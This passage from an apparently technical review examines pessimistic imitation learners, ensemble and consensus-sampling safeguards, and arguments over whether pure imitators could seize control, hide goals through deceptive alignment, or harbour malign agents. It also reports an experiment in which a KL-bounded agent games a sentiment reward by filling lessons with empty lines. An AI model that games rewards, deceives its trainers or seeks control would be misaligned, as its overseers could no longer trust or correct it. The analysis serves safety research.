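As one remedy, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda discuss recording many human decisions first and treating the resulting posterior as a new prior. This works well if the wrong models soon make wrong predictions. If half of them confidently predict one action and half another, a single decision can nearly double the true model's weight. But it barely helps in another case they describe, where one wrong model differs from the true model at the first step, another at the second, and so on. Switching models are wrong models of this kind, so the true model shares the weight with them however long the record is. Its share depends on how many bits it takes to specify what the worker would do in situations the record doesn't cover, and nobody knows that number. If it is 30 bits, α must still admit switches of about 37 bits, which is enough to single out any step in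 the first million.

A larger α would lead to fewer requests, but the set might then exclude the true model. Designers would probably not notice, because the imitator would become more confident.

### Other costs

The guarantees require one of the candidate models to match the human exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think it plausible that a good enough approximation would also keep bad events unlikely, but they do not prove it.

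Caution can also accumulate over many steps until the agent can do nothing useful. If an imitator writes text with a shortfall of 5% at each token, its chance of finishing 256 tokens without making a request is about two in a million. With a shortfall of 0.1%, the chance is 77%. For a regularised agent, the pessimistic probabilities add up to only 1 − θ, where θ is the shortfall, so an agent that always acts must diverge from them by at least −ln(1 − θ) nats at each step. With a shortfall of 10%, it would use up a budget of 20 nats in about 190 steps, even if it imitated as closely as possible.

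Cohen and colleagues respond by letting the agent decline to choose an action. Ideally it then asks a human, who must be available for as long as the agent runs. They suggest that designers could give an interrupted episode a utility of zero, which would encourage the agent to act whenever the constraint permits. They accept that the constraint may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

The pessimistic imitator is also intractable. Cohen and colleagues left open the question of how to approximate it and reported no experiments with it. They hoped their paper would motivate "a major industry effort" to build one. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published attempt to train a language model as a pessimistic imitator, though several methods use parts of the idea.

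### Ensembles in place of the plausible set

The simplest approximation is to train a small ensemble of models separately on the same human data and use their lowest prediction in place of the minimum over the plausible set. Suppose one of ten models gives a harmful action a probability of one in 1,000 and another gives it one in a billion. Their average is at least one in 10,000, so the penalty for taking the action is at most 9.2 nats if the agent is tied to the average, compared with at least 20.7 nats if it is tied to the minimum.

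Taking the minimum protects against errors that some of the models avoid. If all ten overestimate how likely the human is to do something harmful, the minimum will be too high as well. Language models also give nearly every token some probability, so an ensemble of them would give a small probability, rather than zero, to actions the human would never take.

Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) is more optimistic. It treats a finite ensemble of environment models as an approximate posterior, and cites earlier work to support the claim that such an ensemble captures the posterior's main peaks. But a pessimistic imitator may depend on a model far from any peak. If the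 true model has a posterior weight of one in a million, an ensemble of ten random draws from the posterior would include it about one time in 100,000.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, applied a similar rule to real language models. They gave each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters an ensemble of adapters (small sets of extra trained weights). The system commits to an answer only if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is higher than the highest probability any adapter gives each alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible. On multiple-choice questions it committed to a single answer 73–91% of the time, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. Corrupting the supporting text reduced the share of questions on which it committed from 87–92% to 65–71%.

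The experiment shows that disagreement within an ensemble can signal when a language model should not answer, while leaving a tolerable number of questions unanswered. It did not include a reward-seeking agent searching for an answer on which every adapter was wrong. The adapters also share an underlying model, so they may share its mistakes.

Other researchers have applied pessimism to the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes training several reward models and using the lowest score, which prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one of them doesn't overestimate the true reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that covers this case and milder ones,

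r̃ = −β · ln E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where the average is over the possible values of the reward r. If a response is equally likely to deserve 0 or 1, its adjusted reward is 0.38 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. As β falls towards zero, the rule becomes the worst case.

*POETS* (2026) shows that training an ensemble of policies to represent uncertainty can take about as much memory and computation as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. But that uncertainty is about the reward. In the argument of Cohen and colleagues, the agent knows its reward function exactly, so the uncertainty that needs cautious treatment is about the human.

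### Taking the minimum of two models

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used the minimum to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted work. They split the training data in two so that each work appears in only one half, and train one model on each half. The combined model is

p(y) = min( q₁(y), q₂(y) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For any given work, one of the two models has never seen it, and p can be at most 1/Z times as likely as that model to reproduce it. If each model spends half its probability on a different memorised work and the two otherwise agree, the minimum removes both works and keeps everything else.

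Vyas and colleagues divide by Z where the pessimistic imitator would ask for help. This makes little difference when the models agree on nearly everything. If they overlap by only 1%, dividing by Z makes every remaining output 100 times as likely, while the pessimistic imitator would ask for help 99% of the time. In the out-of-office example there is no overlap, so Z is zero and the formula gives no policy.

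They also offer a version that samples from an ordinary model and rejects any output that is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under at least one of the safe models. This caps the likelihood ratio relative to the minimum of the ensemble, though resampling loosens the cap when rejections are common.

Splitting the data works for copyright because a model can memorise a work only by seeing it. But a predictor assigns some probability to a switch to strange behaviour because nothing in the data has ruled it out. Two models trained on different halves of the worker's emails could both do this, and the minimum of their probabilities would then still allow the switch.

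### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models, at least s of which are safe, when it is unknown which ones are safe. Their algorithm picks a model at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. It repeats this for up to R rounds and abstains if it has accepted nothing by then.

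In each round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it. For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of returning one of them in a round is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models, and over R rounds it is at most R times that average. With s = 1 and a single round, the algorithm follows the same rule as the pessimistic imitator: it returns each output with the lowest probability any model assigns it, and abstains with the remaining probability.

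Kalai and colleagues note that when only one model has to be safe (s = 1), one hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain. With three models and s = 2, the algorithm can still answer when one model rejects every output, but two of the models have to be safe. The pessimistic imitator needs only one good model, but any plausible model can block an action.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images that can carry a hidden message. One of the three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every image it generated, so picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no unsafe images in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. They call this a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same image model, so they agreed as closely as any two sources could.

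Separately developed language models may agree much less, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the text. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power of R, so 44 rounds bring it below 1%. If the overlap is one in a million, the method needs millions of rounds, and the bound on risk grows in proportion to that number. Kalai and colleagues also expect the method to work poorly against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

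*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less. In one version, when the algorithm runs out of rounds, it tosses a coin to choose between abstaining and returning one of the best rejected candidates. That may suit a chatbot, but an office agent that did this would sometimes act on a guess when it should have asked.

### Bounding harm instead of copying a person

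Bengio and colleagues use the same plausible set for a different purpose. Their candidates are theories of how the world works, and each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities over the plausible set exceeds a limit. By the same argument as before, if α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this highest probability is never below the true probability of harm.

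The guardrail permits actions no human would take, as long as they are safe according to every plausible theory, so it could allow more superhuman performance than a pessimistic imitator. But to use it, designers need a definition of harm and a source of evidence about harm, which imitation does not require.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the episode, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were rare. With α close to one, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The game has 1,024 equally weighted theories,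 so guaranteeing at most a 1% chance of failure requires α to be below about 0.00001, and the agent may be able to do very little at values that small.

The method also addresses tampering with the evidence. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the sensors record it. While the sensors work, the two theories make the same predictions, so data can't separate them. An average over theories might put nearly all its weight on the wrong one. With a small enough α, both stay in the plausible set until the sensors first fail. If the theory of real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then reject the first attempt to tamper.

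Bengio and colleagues think that neural networks trained to approximate Bayesian inference could make the method practical, but they warn that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They also ask how designers could be sure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A trained approximation of the pessimistic imitator would face the same problem. The proof that the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does applies only to the exact minimum, and optimisation could lead to the actions to which the approximation gives too much probability.

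## The view that imitation without an optimiser is safe

The exploits described so far need an agent that searches for reward. A pure imitator has no reward and only samples from its predictions of what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. They also proved the exploitation theorem with two co-authors, so they trust a predictor acting alone much more than one used to constrain a reinforcement learning agent.

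Cohen and Hutter's main argument is that an imitator that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be a bad imitation, and easy to tell apart from a human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, and a more advanced learner should come closer to this. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from imitation must justify every step of how it would happen.

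The claim covers only extinction, so it could be true of an imitator that leaks client files. It is also probabilistic, because good imitation makes a takeover rare but doesn't rule it out. A predictor that gave a takeover a one-in-a-million chance would have almost the same log loss as one that gave it no chance.

### Whether people lack the will or the ability

Matthew, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion but not their argument. He pointed out that no human has taken total control because no human has been able to, so we have no data on what people would do with that ability. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, supposing they could keep and spend it. He thinks imitators are safe because they will be weak, but that relying on their weakness is unsound in the long run.

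Another commenter replied that most people lose interest in wealth beyond a certain point, that they gain power gradually, and that the vast majority would not want extinction even if they gained control. The last point answers Matthew on extinction but not on tyranny, and the commenter accepted that a random person suddenly in control of humanity would pose a significant risk of tyranny.

An imitator is weak partly because it copies people's limits. If the people it copies cannot produce a working plan to seize control, a faithful copy cannot either. This protection weakens if the copy's circumstances differ from the original's, for example if a company runs a million copies at a hundred times human speed. The copies might then have abilities that no person ever had, and records of human behaviour would be a poor guide to how they would use them.

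### Agents inside a universal predictor

In 2016 Christiano described a danger in predictors like Solomonoff induction, which consider every possible program and favour short ones. A short program can specify a simple universe, and intelligent life may evolve there. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that restates the argument, gives Conway's Game of Life as an example of very simple rules that produce complex results. Christiano also retold the argument as a story in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021).

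The inhabitants discover that their physics is a tiny program and suspect that someone elsewhere makes predictions by reasoning about such programs. They want to influence that person's decisions, so they work out which data the predictor is likely to receive and arrange part of their universe to encode it, perhaps through high-energy experiments or the positions of star-sized clumps of matter. Their program now predicts our data correctly, so the predictor gives it more weight. At an important moment they encode something false, which for an imitator means an action no human would take.

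An honest program must specify the laws of our universe and the exact place the data come from, such as one hard drive on Earth. Specifying the place takes many bits. The inhabitants can choose places that are easy to describe and use many of them at once. Christiano thinks this gives them an overwhelming advantage. If he is right, sampling offers no protection, because their program would hold most of the weight and the imitator would usually follow it when it turned malicious.

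Cohen and Hutter answer that the inhabitants must also choose which data to output. If they pick at random from all the important and exploitable worlds, the improbability of their picking our hard drive matches the extra complexity the predictor needs to specify it, so the advantage disappears. The comparison is then between a program that samples directly from those worlds and one that specifies a universe whose inhabitants decide to do the same sampling. Cohen and Hutter think the direct program is much simpler, and it never switches from accurate predictions to harmful ones. They add that if the indirect explanation were simpler, we should also believe it about our own lifetime of observations.

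Cohen put rough numbers on this comparison in the 2021 discussion:

| What the program must specify | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 |
| The program has not yet started its output | 18 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly which output they control | 40 |
| They decide to reproduce important data | 15 |
| They later turn | 5 |
| Indirect program, total | 96 |
| Direct program, total | 30 |

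A gap of 66 bits would give the indirect program about 10⁻²⁰ of the direct program's weight. Christiano objected that a program could instead scan many worlds for patterns that look like deliberate signals, and that such a pattern should be easier to specify than "an important prediction". Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits and thought, very preliminarily, that the two kinds of scan are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. His range for the guessing step alone was much wider, from 18 to 150 bits, so the numbers don't settle which program is simpler.

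Christiano's main doubt is whether any advanced civilisation would want to do this. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different doubt, which is whether the inhabitants could understand the predictor well enough to control it with less computing power than the predictor needs. A reply there points out that algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ widely in efficiency, so such a difference in computing power would not be unusual.

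*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defends a predictor whose world model consists of causal variables with few direct links between them. Adding an agent with goals to such a model takes extra bits, and 10 extra bits reduce its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. The agent could also make the model's predictions worse. This only partly answers Christiano's argument, because his agents evolve inside a different, very short program and don't have to be added to a model of our world. An agent that waits before manipulating predictions also doesn't make them worse in the meantime. Restricting the kind of model may help more, because a predictor that cannot simulate whole universes cannot contain their inhabitants. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks his argument is possibly correct rather than likely correct for the systems people will end up building.

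### Whether optimal behaviour is simpler than human behaviour

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe*, argues that because human decisions come from planning, a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should learn something like the human planning process. But we shouldn't expect it to learn that process exactly. A person might plan over a limited period, or want only a limited amount of anything, and the imitator might learn the process without those limits. Whatever its goal, a planner with no limits has reasons to acquire resources and influence. Krueger says he is quite uncertain how much this matters.

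Cohen and Hutter reply that a system able to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. No human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of success, as an optimal planner would, and even very thorough human effort, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is nothing like that. Records of human behaviour are therefore strong evidence against the unlimited planner as a model of people. The planner could fit those records only as part of a model in which people act like humans in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones, which Cohen and Hutter call "curiously cumbersome". They also doubt that developers could build a dataset of optimal actions alone, since people generally cannot recognise which actions are optimal.

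A commenter on Krueger's post reached a similar conclusion by imagining a second model used to distinguish the imitator from the human. This model would easily detect an imitator seizing the laboratory with weapons, but it might need access to the imitator's internal states to detect subtler methods. Krueger replied that he didn't expect people to achieve indistinguishable imitation in the time available, and was worried about the systems they would actually build in the coming decades.

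His concern applies more to a neural network than to an ideal Bayesian predictor. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and until it learned them it would plan more ambitiously than any human. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to correct this, because training favours small changes that improve predictions. But this correction improves predictions only where the data include people planning within those limits. The danger is greatest for half-trained models and for situations the data barely cover.

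### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of deceptive alignment in a 2019 paper on learned optimisation, and Cohen and Hutter restate it for imitation. Training might produce a network that contains a mesa-optimiser, a part that pursues a goal of its own. This part would correctly believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will alter its parameters if it fails to imitate the human, and that its outputs will affect the world after deployment. So it would imitate well during training to protect its parameters, and pursue its goal later. On the training data, it could be as accurate as an imitator with no such goal. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this might happen.

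Cohen and Hutter object that the 2019 examples concern a different kind of training, model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns directly from the rewards for its actions. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any machine learning method, but Cohen and Hutter respond that evidence about one algorithm doesn't establish a claim about another. Their objection applies only to systems that never go through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover most language models that people use as assistants.

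Cohen and Hutter also question where the mesa-optimiser's beliefs would come from. Prediction training favours a mesa-optimiser only if it helps the network produce an accurate prediction before the current computation ends. To do that, the mesa-optimiser needs a model of the network it works in and of the inputs from outside. It doesn't need a model in which its outputs change the world, or in which anything continues after the next parameter update. A network trained on text about machine learning would learn the relevant facts anyway, but Cohen and Hutter distinguish understanding the world from modelling how one's own possible actions would affect it.

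Their last argument is that, during training, the mesa-optimiser's only useful job is to approve the output of whichever part of the network computes what a human would do. As they put it, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore replace the mesa-optimiser with something that always approves, or put its parameters to better use. The mesa-optimiser cannot steer the updates to protect itself, because it has only one acceptable action.

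Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture. The same parameters might both compute the imitation and determine whether it is allowed. Even then, they expect the second function to decay, just as a network that identifies both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if it were then trained only on pictures. The decay could be slow, though. If approval is already almost certain, changing the parameters behind it barely affects the prediction, so they may receive almost no training signal. Cohen and Hutter report no experiments on how long the second function would last.

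### Three briefer arguments

Cohen and Hutter also answer two arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and one drawn from a short story by the writer Gwern Branwen.

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor must decide what to think about, and that whatever makes those decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, which it could pursue better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that those decisions have only ever had visible effects inside the computation. They argue that the simplest adequate model of the decisions includes only those effects, so the decision-maker has no reason to look for ways to affect anything outside.

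In 2023 Yudkowsky pointed out that a system that can simulate a human reasoning from goals to actions must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but note that a plan inside a simulation has no effect until something carries it out. If the imitator simulates an office worker planning to order computers, the plan is a set of values in memory, and no email goes to a supplier unless the imitator outputs one. Cohen and Hutter add that predicting people requires only the rather lazy planning that people do.

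In Branwen's 2022 story, a system that imitates text comes to believe it is in the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think it would adopt this belief only if someone set up the story deliberately. They add that even then, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the real world. This reply answers the worry about extinction but not about smaller crimes, because a human author can easily write a villain who sends threatening emails, and an imitator with an email account could send them.

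### Sampling and searching

The reply to Krueger is compatible with the exploitation theorem of Cohen and colleagues, although the theorem depends on switching models, such as one that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few. Such a model is cumbersome, meaning that it has a long description and therefore a low weight, but the theorem only requires that the weight not be too low. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the model has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. That weight rarely matters when the predictor is sampled, but it matters a great deal when an optimiser searches for ways to exploit the model.

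Suppose an imitator of the office worker meets 1,000 novel events, and at each one a different switching model, 20 bits longer than the ordinary model, predicts harmful behaviour. At each event the imitator follows the switch with a probability of 2⁻²⁰. The chance that it ever does so is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095%,

or about one run in 1,050. A regularised agent needs only one of these events, and can follow the switch every time for at most 13.9 nats.

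| Extra bits in the switch | Chance that a sampler follows any of 1,000 switches | Most an optimiser pays for one switch | Reward that covers this at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.095% | 13.9 nats | 1.4 |
| 40 | about one in a billion | 27.7 nats | 2.8 |
| 100 | about one in 10²⁷ | 69.3 nats | 6.9 |

Each extra bit halves the sampler's risk but adds only 0.69 nats to the optimiser's penalty. Real switches to a capable and harmful policy probably take far more than 20 bits. This makes a sampler very safe, but an optimiser can still gain by switching if enough reward is at stake.

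The sampler's risk doesn't grow indefinitely either. Ebtekar and Cohen assign a stopping probability to each moment of a history, and the probabilities for any one history add up to less than one. Suppose 10 of the 20 bits describe the event and the other 10 describe the harmful policy. A history can then contain at most about 1,000 events this easy to describe. The total risk from switches to that policy therefore stays below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, however long the imitator runs. This assumes that the true model of the worker holds nearly all the remaining weight.

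A risk of 0.1% is still too high if the outcome is a catastrophe or if there are many copies. If a million copies each met 1,000 such events, about 950 would follow a switch. They would probably keep following it, because after each strange action the predictor assigns a higher probability to the next one.

Developers can also introduce a search without training on a reward. If they draw 1,000 actions at the out-of-office reply and keep the one that scores best, the chance of a 20-bit switch at that event rises from about one in a million to as much as 0.1%. A prompt can have a stronger effect. Suppose someone asks the imitator to continue the record of a worker whose results were the best in a million. If the switching model always achieves such results and the ordinary model does so one time in a million, the switching model's probability rises from 2⁻²⁰ to about 49% by Bayes' rule.

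Feedback after deployment can also introduce optimisation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that if developers select saved versions of a predictor, or its outputs, by the error they measure after deployment, they put pressure on the predictor to steer the world. A predictor can forecast the effects of its own outputs without this pressure, as long as nobody optimises it for those effects. To claim that a system has no optimiser, developers therefore have to check how they choose and use its outputs as well as how they trained it.

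### Errors that compound

Ordinary imitation errors are far more common than switches. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations that the human reaches, and an episode lasts T steps. One mistake may lead to a situation that the human never reached and the training data don't cover, where further mistakes are likely. In the worst case, the imitator gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

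In an episode of T steps, a first mistake at step t leads to at most T − t + 1 wrong steps, including the mistake itself. If mistakes are spread evenly, the chance of a first mistake at each step is about ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most about T²ε/2. If mistakes are concentrated at the start, it can reach T²ε, the standard bound for behaviour cloning. With 1,000 steps and one mistake in 10,000, that bound is 100 wrong steps per episode. An imitator that recovered immediately from each mistake would average 0.1.

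The square comes from adding up losses over the rest of the episode, so it doesn't apply to a single catastrophe. The chance that the imitator ever leaves the human's path is at most Tε, or 10% in this example, so it can cause a catastrophe at most 10 percentage points more often than the human does. This guarantee is weak, but most departures would be harmless because nothing steers them towards harm. If an imitator of the office worker goes wrong, it is more likely to send a garbled email than to carry out a harmful plan.

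Compounding errors weaken Cohen and Hutter's main argument, because training measures the imitator's accuracy only in situations that people reached. Designers can reduce the problem by having the human demonstrate what to do in situations the imitator reaches, or by letting the imitator ask for help.

### Copying people who do harm

Even a perfect imitator would be only as safe as the person it copies. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. An imitator may meet such circumstances more often than that person did, if only because it can work continuously in thousands of places.

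Copying one person many times also means that all the copies could fail at once. If one employee in 10,000 would sabotage a power station under a certain kind of pressure, a company with a million different employees has about 100 potential saboteurs. If the company instead runs a million copies of one person, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that every copy is a potential saboteur. The average number of saboteurs is the same in both cases. Designers can choose their demonstrators carefully, but they cannot easily test how a person would behave in a situation nobody has faced.

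### An imitator that keeps learning

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system trained only to imitate people cannot acquire their ability to keep learning on the job for months and years. He compares human learning to the way a chess program improves by playing against itself. A network could learn to copy the program's moves at each stage up to grandmaster level, but he doesn't believe it could then keep improving on its own, far beyond the best play it had seen.

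Developers could add a separate method for learning after deployment, but the system would then no longer be a pure imitator. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player that starts by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it goes on to learn from the game's score. Cohen and Hutter's argument would apply to the system at deployment but might no longer apply after a month of further learning.

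Cole Wyeth, who defends imitation in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, thinks a better imitator could copy human learning too. It would still train only on predicting people, but over much longer periods, so that it learned the way they do. Developers could then run a faithful simulation of a human researcher faster as computers improved. A reader of Byrnes's post likewise thinks language models could keep learning within a very long context, since they can write down intermediate results and build on them. But the reader accepts that this is unlikely to come from imitating people who leave no written record of how they learned. Most of what a worker learns in a year never gets written down, though laboratory notebooks and drafts might record some of it.

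Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and treat imitation learners more lightly. If Byrnes is right, the most useful imitators will be those whose developers have added another way of learning, so a regulator could not classify them by their original training alone.

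## Whether language models leave room for the exploit

Cohen and colleagues' exploitation theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, so it doesn't establish how much probability a language model assigns to things no demonstrator would do. An agent with a budget of 20 nats can produce a particular text every time if the model assigns it a probability of one in a million, but it would need 921 nats if the probability were one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

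### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues ran their experiment on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. In a written conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent writes the teacher's lines and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and this score is the agent's reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Mixtral also serves as the reference policy, predicting what the teacher would write.

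They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but found no strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. So they built the limit into the policy. At each token, one trained layer takes Mixtral's internal activations and outputs changes to Mixtral's next-token probabilities and how much of the remaining divergence budget to use. The program then mixes the changed distribution with Mixtral's own until the divergence matches that amount. Over the first half of the 6 million training steps, the budget rose from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats.

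The agents learned to exchange empty lines. DistilBERT scores the student's empty reply to the teacher as neutral, which earns 0.5. A cheerful reply could earn nearly twice that, but an empty exchange uses far fewer tokens, so more of them fit in an episode. Suppose an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while an empty one takes 8 tokens. A 256-token episode then has room for 6 ordinary exchanges, which earn 5.4 in total, or 32 empty ones, which earn 16.

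Much of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. For 40 further empty lines to add less than 1 nat in total, Mixtral must give each one a probability of about 97.5%. The 20-nat agent also changed the transcript from double to single spacing, which again added divergence only once and made room for more replies. The 10-nat agent's budget was too small to make that change or to make silence certain, but the agent used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

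Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first-named policy, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the reference | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against the reference | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
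| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The 10-nat agents left about the same share of their lines empty as before, and the 20-nat agents left a larger share empty, even though the average divergence per token was halved. They advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token. A 20-nat budget over 512 tokens and a 10-nat budget over 256 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with 20 nats can make a switch that uses more divergence and then has longer to benefit from it.

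### How often real teachers say nothing

In the experiment, a budget of 10 or 20 nats did not keep the teacher's behaviour acceptable. To show that the agent exploited a mistake in the predictor, we would also need to know how often that behaviour occurs in the predictor's training data.

Cohen and colleagues estimate this by judgement. An agent within 10 nats of Mixtral can always do something that Mixtral gives a probability of one in e¹⁰, or about one in 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." They therefore guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

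The guess is reasonable, but the threshold of one in 22,000 is right only for an agent that is silent in every episode. For an agent that falls into repeated silence in half its episodes, silence alone puts it more than 10 nats from the data only if fewer than about one conversation in 1.9 billion contains such silence. The 10-nat agents succeeded only moderately, so their true threshold is somewhere between these figures.

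Nobody measured the frequency either. Mixtral learned from documents, and some documents, such as worksheets and script templates, have speaker labels with nothing after them. A document with three blank lines for the teacher will probably have a fourth. Mixtral's predictions could therefore be accurate, in which case the agent found a rare pattern in the data. A KL budget can fail this way even when the reference is a perfect copy. A better predictor would help only if Mixtral gives silence too much probability.

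The simulated student also made silence easier to maintain. Mixtral wrote the student's lines at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If an empty reply is twice as likely as the main alternative, it becomes about a million times as likely. A simulated student only somewhat inclined to stay silent would therefore almost never speak, though a real student would probably ask what was going on.

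Cohen and colleagues also trained few agents, three with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is fair if the aim is to study strong optimisers, the subject of the theorem, but it removes a case where training failed to find the high-reward strategy. The confidence intervals in the table are the size one would expect from about 300 pairs of transcripts, so they reflect variation between transcripts, not between training runs. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old and fairly weak judge, although a judge needs little skill to see that a conversation made of blank lines is worse than an ordinary one.

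The trained part of the agent is more of a concern. Its roughly 393 million weights form a single linear layer on top of Mixtral's activations. This layer can adjust what Mixtral already computes but cannot do much planning of its own. The agent may have settled on a simple routine because it could not learn a complicated one, whatever Mixtral's probabilities were. A more capable agent might find a strategy with a higher reward for the same budget, or every complicated strategy might be too improbable under Mixtral to fit that budget.

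Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They also concede that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies have short descriptions. The agents created the unusual situation themselves from the first turn, rather than waiting for an unprecedented event. The experiment is good evidence for one step of the argument, that a predictor can be pushed into a simple pattern for a one-off penalty and will then continue predicting that pattern.

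In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, a reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In both cases an optimiser searches within a small distance for the place where a learned model fails. The reader wondered whether the penalty should also compare summaries of the whole text, since a silent lesson looks odd in summary even when each blank line looks likely given the previous ones. The reader thought a penalty based on the true human policy would do this automatically. This is correct, because by the chain rule the divergence between whole texts is at least as large as the divergence between any summaries of them. A summary penalty would help only if the model that predicts the summaries makes fewer mistakes than the one that predicts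 the tokens.

### Overoptimisation curves

Cohen and colleagues suggest that their argument helps explain an older and better-measured result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its rankings, then optimised language models to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

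They fitted the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For an agent that draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest (best-of-n), and for one trained by reinforcement learning, the fits were

R = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n,

R = d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α is roughly how much real quality the agent initially gains per unit of d, and β is how fast the proxy's errors overtake that gain. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength.) The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

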